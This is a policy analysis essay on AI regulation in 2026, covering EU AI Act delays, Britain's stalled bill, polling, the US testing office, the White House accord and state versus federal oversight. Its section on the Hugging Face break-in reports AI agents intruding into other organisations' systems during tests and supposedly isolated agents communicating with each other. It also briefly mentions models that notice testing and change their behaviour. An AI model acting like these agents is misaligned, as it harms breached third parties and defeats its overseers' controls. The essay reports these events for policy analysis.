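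The Trump administration applied pressure too, but mostly against other rules. In April 2025 American officials objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published anyway. In August Trump threatened tariffs over digital taxes and Europe's laws on online services and markets, but the Omnibus did not change those laws. The *Financial Times* reported in November that the EU had been discussing changes to the AI Act with his administration, so American pressure may have made the delay more attractive. But the Commission did not make the changes the administration had demanded most forcefully.

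There was also a practical reason for delay. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for finishing the technical standards for high-risk AI, and companies can hardly prove that their software meets unfinished standards. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission's first version of the Omnibus tied the new start dates to the standards being ready and used the 2027 and 2028 dates only as the latest possible start dates, which suggests that the missing standards were not just an excuse.

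The EU was also postponing rules unrelated to AI. In April 2025 it delayed laws on companies' environmental reporting and on abuses in their supply chains. These delays were part of a broad effort to reduce paperwork, which would probably have reached the AI Act even if nobody had talked about an AI race.

The Omnibus barely changed the rules for frontier models, including the dates for complying with them and enforcing them. It made the AI Office responsible for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent.

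Worries about competitiveness very likely helped to delay Europe's protections for job applicants and borrowers, but they have not yet weakened its rules on catastrophic risk. A government trying to win a race to the most capable AI would have loosened the rules for frontier models first. Europe's choice makes more sense as ordinary commercial policy, since thousands of European companies make or use high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and lending, while most of the companies covered by the frontier rules are American.

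Another European case shows that timing can mislead. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, explaining that legislators were unlikely to agree on it. Some members of the European Parliament suspected a concession, because Vice President Vance had criticized European regulation in Paris that same week. But the Commission must have prepared the annual work program containing the withdrawal before Vance spoke.

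### Britain's missing bill

Before the British election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning, it said in the King's Speech that it would seek to legislate, but it did not include an AI bill in its program. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would come within a year and turn developers' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties.

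The government's priorities then seemed to shift. In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer said he wanted Britain to become one of the great AI superpowers. In February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Later that month *The Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared driving AI companies away.

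A dispute over copyright also delayed legislation. Musicians and authors were fighting a plan to let developers train models on their work, and the House of Lords repeatedly amended another bill to protect them. By June 2025 ministers reportedly wanted a broader AI bill that would cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. They could have introduced a short bill on frontier developers alone, but members of Parliament would probably have tried to add copyright provisions to it.

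As of September 2026, the government's plans still did not include a frontier AI bill. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law.

Britain is a clearer example than Europe of competitive pressure delaying a frontier safety rule. The rule was aimed at the companies building the most powerful models, and people inside the governing party reportedly cited competition as a reason for the delay. But Britain was competing for American investment and goodwill, not racing China to superintelligence. In September 2025 American companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain as the two governments signed a technology agreement. Washington suspended the agreement that December over other trade disputes.

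The AI Security Institute kept testing frontier models under its new name, but without a law, it depends on developers agreeing to give it access.

### Rules made in the name of leadership or security

American presidents have also used rivalry to justify safety measures. In 2023, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to order developers to report their safety tests. A year later, in a memorandum on advancing American leadership in AI, he told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

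The Trump administration turned that institute into CAISI in June 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers, and its comparisons with Chinese models gave the administration another reason to keep it. The administration also cited national security as the reason for its export order against Fable 5, which was harsher than anything in the state laws.

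Members of Congress often claim to pursue both safety and national leadership. The FRONTIER Act, whose supporters say America must lead the world, had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, combines proposals for government-led testing of AI models with a bill to train more American scientists. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

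These examples suggest that competitive framing affects which safety rules governments adopt more than whether they adopt any. Officials concerned about foreign rivals will readily support testing for cyberattacks or guarding models against theft, but they have less reason to make companies publish their safety plans, since foreign governments can read them too.

Trump's competitive and economic motives are hard to separate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that he resists anything that could hinder the AI industry because he considers it critical to global competition and an engine for the stock market. He would still have the second reason without competition from China.

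### What people choose

Politicians who put leadership first might say that voters want them to. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what people want from AI rules in an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries, which they ran in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The researchers randomly varied three features of the proposals:

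- The purpose was either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. Safety added about 12 percentage points, while international rules and government authorship each added about 3.

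The 12-point figure understates how often safety beat innovation, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of the pairs. To produce that average, safety must have won roughly 61 percent of the pairs in which the purposes differed. By the same reasoning, international rules beat national ones only about 53 percent of the time.

| Country | Points added by safety | Points added by international rules |
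|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | No clear effect |
| South Africa | 14 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | 5 |
| India | No clear effect | 5 |
| China | No clear effect | −4 |

British respondents preferred safety most strongly, although their government had shelved its frontier bill. In China and India the effect of safety was small and fell just short of statistical significance. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty, because the agreement of these two countries matters most. International rules were more popular for warfare than for the workplace or policing, except in China.

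Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. Safety added 8.5 points less among the first group, which includes most legislators and senior officials. This difference may help explain why governments and voters disagree, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so the result needs confirmation.

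They conclude that the American approach is the one least in line with what people want, even among Americans. For frontier AI, that conclusion goes further than their evidence. Someone who wants safe policing software may have no opinion about audits of a model that could help make a pathogen. Asking people to choose between purposes for regulation may also have favored safety, because most people expect regulation to protect them and might think of other ways to encourage innovation. Participants in the experiment didn't have to consider falling behind a rival, and they couldn't choose rules made by a state or province.

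### Asking about China directly

Some American polls do mention China, and the answers depend heavily on whether people have to choose between caution and speed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey that asked 1,001 registered voters whether they preferred careful development of AI to manage its risks or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Republicans and men were more likely than Democrats and women to want speed, but majorities of every group preferred caution.

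When people can support both staying ahead of China and slowing AI down, many do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but more wanted to slow it down. These views are compatible if people want China to slow down too, or think the United States could lose some of its lead and still stay ahead. Some people may not have noticed the tension.

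In July 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing AI, and 22 percent thought it not too important or not important at all. Most measurements put the United States ahead, but Americans were three times as likely to say that China was ahead as to say that their own country was, though many were unsure. So a widespread belief that America has already won cannot explain the modest support for racing.

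In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, who cared more about competing with China.

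The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, put the race argument to voters much earlier. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported on its survey of 1,118 Americans, in which 63 percent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The survey tried five versions of the argument that America should build such AI before China does, and most people rejected each one. The institute campaigns for stronger AI rules, so it had an interest in the answers.

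None of these surveys included the possible downsides of caution, so people could choose "careful", an attractive word, without giving anything up. A better question would be whether they would accept an extra three months of safety testing if it meant that China had the best AI for two of those months. Some of the eight in ten would probably change their minds, but a great many would have to before more people chose speed than caution.

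### What voters did in November

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave politicians a stronger reason to pay attention. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers.

Much of this was about data centers, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the factor as "AI data centers", which people oppose partly because of the electricity and water they use. Someone who voted against a data center next door may never have thought about catastrophic risk. Still, most voters also said AI does more harm than good, and those were the voters who opposed data centers. AI also mattered less than other issues, since about nine in ten voters named the cost of living as a major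 factor (CBS News, 2026).

Voters' low interest in AI could explain how governments have been able to favor speed while most people wanted caution. A voter who wants safety rules but cares more about grocery prices will not punish a senator who opposes those rules. An AI company cares a great deal about the rules and can pay lobbyists to argue its case. If AI keeps becoming more important to voters, politicians will find it harder to ignore the public's preference for caution.

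Most Americans want more regulation of AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), but they disagree about who should do it. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The differences among the first three are too small to rank them. Voters who want Washington to act also doubt the people who would write the law. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about four in ten adults trusted neither party to handle AI.

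## Can national governments do the job?

The US government can oversee frontier AI only if it has people who can test the models, legal power over the companies that build them, and leaders who want to use that power. In late 2026 it was short of all three. Britain has more testers than the United States, but little more power over American developers.

### The American testing office

CAISI, originally the AI Safety Institute, was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

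The office has better access to models than its size would suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the office, reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can also measure capabilities that the safeguards would block. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

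The office's obvious weakness is money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which is less than the $15 million that Trahan's office cited. If an expert costs $400,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 25 of them and leaves nothing for computing. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would write the office into law and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the office needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the office could hire.

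The office has also struggled to keep a director. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has filled in since.

Then CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has continued to work with outside partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry test that the company Scale AI released in October to help agencies judge the risk from AI models. A better test is useful, but it doesn't replace the government's own findings on particular models. Some of those findings should stay secret, such as details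 that would help an attacker, but if they all do, nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISI is doing its job.

The White House has meanwhile drawn the office closer. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the office more influence and perhaps money. Both could happen. A director who can take a warning directly to the White House is more useful, but the public would have less reason to trust a reassuring report.

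### Britain's larger office

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes some of the British institute's work. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. It also studies whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behavior.

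A national government can hire the necessary people if it is willing to pay them. Britain did so in about three years, even though it has far fewer frontier developers than the United States, and its AI testing institute survived a change of governing party in 2024. But if an American developer stopped cooperating, British testers could examine its model only after public release, too late for their advice to affect the launch.

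Even a well-funded office would find AI agents hard to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read every step could miss a serious mistake.

### What federal agencies can demand

No federal law requires a frontier developer to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an incident to an AI regulator. In May 2026, after Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, Trump administration officials considered requiring developers to get government clearance before some releases, and the White House economist Kevin Hassett compared the idea to new drug approval, according to National Law Review. But the order Trump signed in June asked only for voluntary review.

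Agencies do have older powers that reach AI companies.

| Power | What the government can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with CAISI | Early access to models | The developer can refuse |
| FTC investigations | Documents and written answers, which courts can enforce | Covers consumer protection and competition, not catastrophic risk as such |
| Export controls | A bar on foreign access to a model | Creates no general duty to test models or report incidents |
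| Federal contracts | Any condition the developer accepts | Binds only companies that want the contract |

The FTC has the strongest power to demand information from companies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protected children who use chatbots as companions. It can also act against a company that lies about safety, but it usually cannot fine the company for a first deception, only for violating a later order.

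Criminal law is a poor substitute for safety rules. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally get into computers without permission. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers without being told to, prosecutors may struggle to find a person who intended it.

As long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, a later president could also use it to demand test results from developers, as Biden did. But a developer might well sue, and the next president could drop the demand in a day.

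### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

The accord fits on one page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises

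- controls that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and that keep models out of systems they should not enter,
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix them if they don't,
- an independent outside auditor, and
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and the auditor.

These promises resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act but are not legally binding, so if a company never hired an auditor, no agency could fine it and no court could order it to comply. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance, at the signing, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Biden had obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023.

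The FTC may be able to enforce the accord indirectly. It has long treated a broken public promise about privacy as a deceptive practice, and it could try the same argument with a broken promise about safety. It would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and the company would reply that it had only stated an aim.

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would mean early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter reportedly covers whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence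 Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative website RedState, quotes Clayton as saying the first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord. In early November, the Associated Press reported that the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that when officials met the signatories on December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and their board committees "will aim" to meet by that date.

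The accord would provide more outside checking than the 2023 promises had produced, but, oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will check. The company also chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select, and the accord would leave that arrangement in place. California has gone further by passing laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

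The signatories also plan to "meet regularly to establish standards". Competitors who do that without a statute authorizing it face antitrust risk, and Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. A law that set the standards would remove much of this risk, so the companies have a reason to want one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

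Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems on July 11–13, 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. CAISI was poorly prepared to respond, since the government confirmed its director's resignation that same day.

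No frontier law required Hugging Face to tell anybody, because those laws put that duty on developers of frontier models. OpenAI's duty is less clear. With no reported deaths or injuries, California's SB 53, the only such law in force, would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, later found that agents OpenAI was supposed to have isolated had been communicating with one another. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that met the law's condition.

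If SB 53 did apply, OpenAI had until August 4 to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have made the deadline July 23. Neither rule could have produced a warning before the attack ended, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

The public got a full account on August 26, when OpenAI and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. None of the three is a government body. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate, but it could have refused.

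The federal response was slow. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry in the second week of September, about two months after the attack, and the White House accord followed at the end of the month. A stronger CAISI could have examined the agents' records in July if OpenAI had let it. The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have helped more than the current version, which no longer counts a failed safeguard alone as an incident.

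A developer can take even longer to disclose a breach. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

### When the target is abroad

The 2026 intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal raises a different problem, because the system belonged to a foreign government. Australia's Privacy Act requires an agency or company that holds personal information to notify the national privacy regulator and the people affected of a breach likely to cause serious harm. That duty falls on the data holder, so a foreign developer that discovered its agent had entered the system would not have to report it to Australia under that scheme just because its agent was responsible.

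American state law would not reliably fill the gap. An intrusion that injured nobody might not count as a critical safety incident, and if it did, California's developers would report it to a state emergency office. The state could pass on a warning, but the federal government already shares intelligence with Australia and could warn it much faster. This is one of the better arguments for a national reporting office, though the office would work only if the law defined incidents broadly enough that developers had to report such intrusions.

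### Investigating the companies

The FTC started looking at AI companies before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, according to Axios. On September 30 an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Crowell & Moring reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, congressional committees and state attorneys general are also becoming more aggressive.

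The government is more willing to confront the industry in these inquiries than in the accord. But the FTC is not well insulated from the president, who removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he leads the agency investigating some of the companies while helping to manage their voluntary deal with the White House. He may learn things in one job that help him in the other, or he may be reluctant to embarrass the signatories.

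Hawley's inquiry can compel answers only with his committee's support. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, though a Democratic chair could continue the inquiry. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election day that his party would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, Lau and colleagues report.

### Money and votes in 2026

AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence who would write the rules. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national framework, and the first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own groups to support candidates for state office.

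On the other side, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, helps lead the group. These early figures are not totals for the election, but they suggest that opponents of stricter rules began with several times as much money.

Despite that money, the new Congress does not look friendly to light regulation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. The industry's donors gave to candidates in both parties, and most voters cared more about the cost of living than about frontier AI, so the result was neither a defeat for those donors nor a vote on the technology. Still, the committee chairs who take over in January have promised investigations, which take much less political effort than passing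 a law.

Democrats also raised their number of governors by six, to 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. This increases the number of state officials who might act if the federal government stalls.

### Can a divided government pass a law?

The outgoing Congress has a poor record. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan split up their June draft partly because a single bill could have gone to eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January will die, and its sponsors will have to start again.

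Democrats could face the same disputes over committee jurisdiction. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own committees. The Senate has not decided whether to create a new committee either.

Getting enough votes is even harder. Even if Democrats all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if all members voted, 31 House Republicans. A bill that Trump dislikes has almost no chance unless enough Republicans break with him on AI.

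A bill that the president can tolerate has a better chance of passing. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though he doubted that this would satisfy their voters. Nat Purser, who works for a group that supports mandatory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" because the public is more engaged and states are passing laws. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus led by members of both parties.

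Mandatory incident reporting looks like the easiest place to start. The FRONTIER Act and a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell both include it, and Trump's own task force is studying it. A law limited to reporting could avoid most of the fight over preemption by leaving state rules alone, though it would not settle that fight. It would have given the federal government the right to be told about the Hugging Face attack, but not the power to stop another one.

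### One overseer or several

A single national overseer can change direction quickly. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but a president could still leave it without a director, and Congress could underfund it. State laws have been reversed too, as in Colorado, but New York's law stays in force even if California reverses its own.

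The states' weakness is expertise. If four states each hired 25 testers, each team might have only one or two people who understood pathogens. A single office of 100 testers could have a whole group for biology and another for cyberattacks. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, argues that even the federal government lacks the experts to give policymakers more than infrequent and superficial briefings on frontier AI.

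Hiring skilled staff also creates a risk of capture. Several leaders of the British institute came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because those companies employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Staff from these companies understand the industry well but may share its assumptions, and some will hope to go back. A state office of lawyers and emergency planners faces less risk of capture, mainly because the companies have less reason to hire its staff.

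Several overseers can all miss the same incident. New York and Illinois copied much of California's definition of a critical safety incident, which makes the laws cheaper to follow but means that an intrusion that falls outside one may fall outside all three. A state would be a more useful backstop if it required reports of unauthorized intrusions even when nobody is hurt.

Gridlock in Congress does less harm while state laws remain in force, but states depend on the federal government for technical knowledge they cannot afford to produce. When CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations, officials in California and New York lost a source of evidence for judging whether a developer's safety plan was any good.
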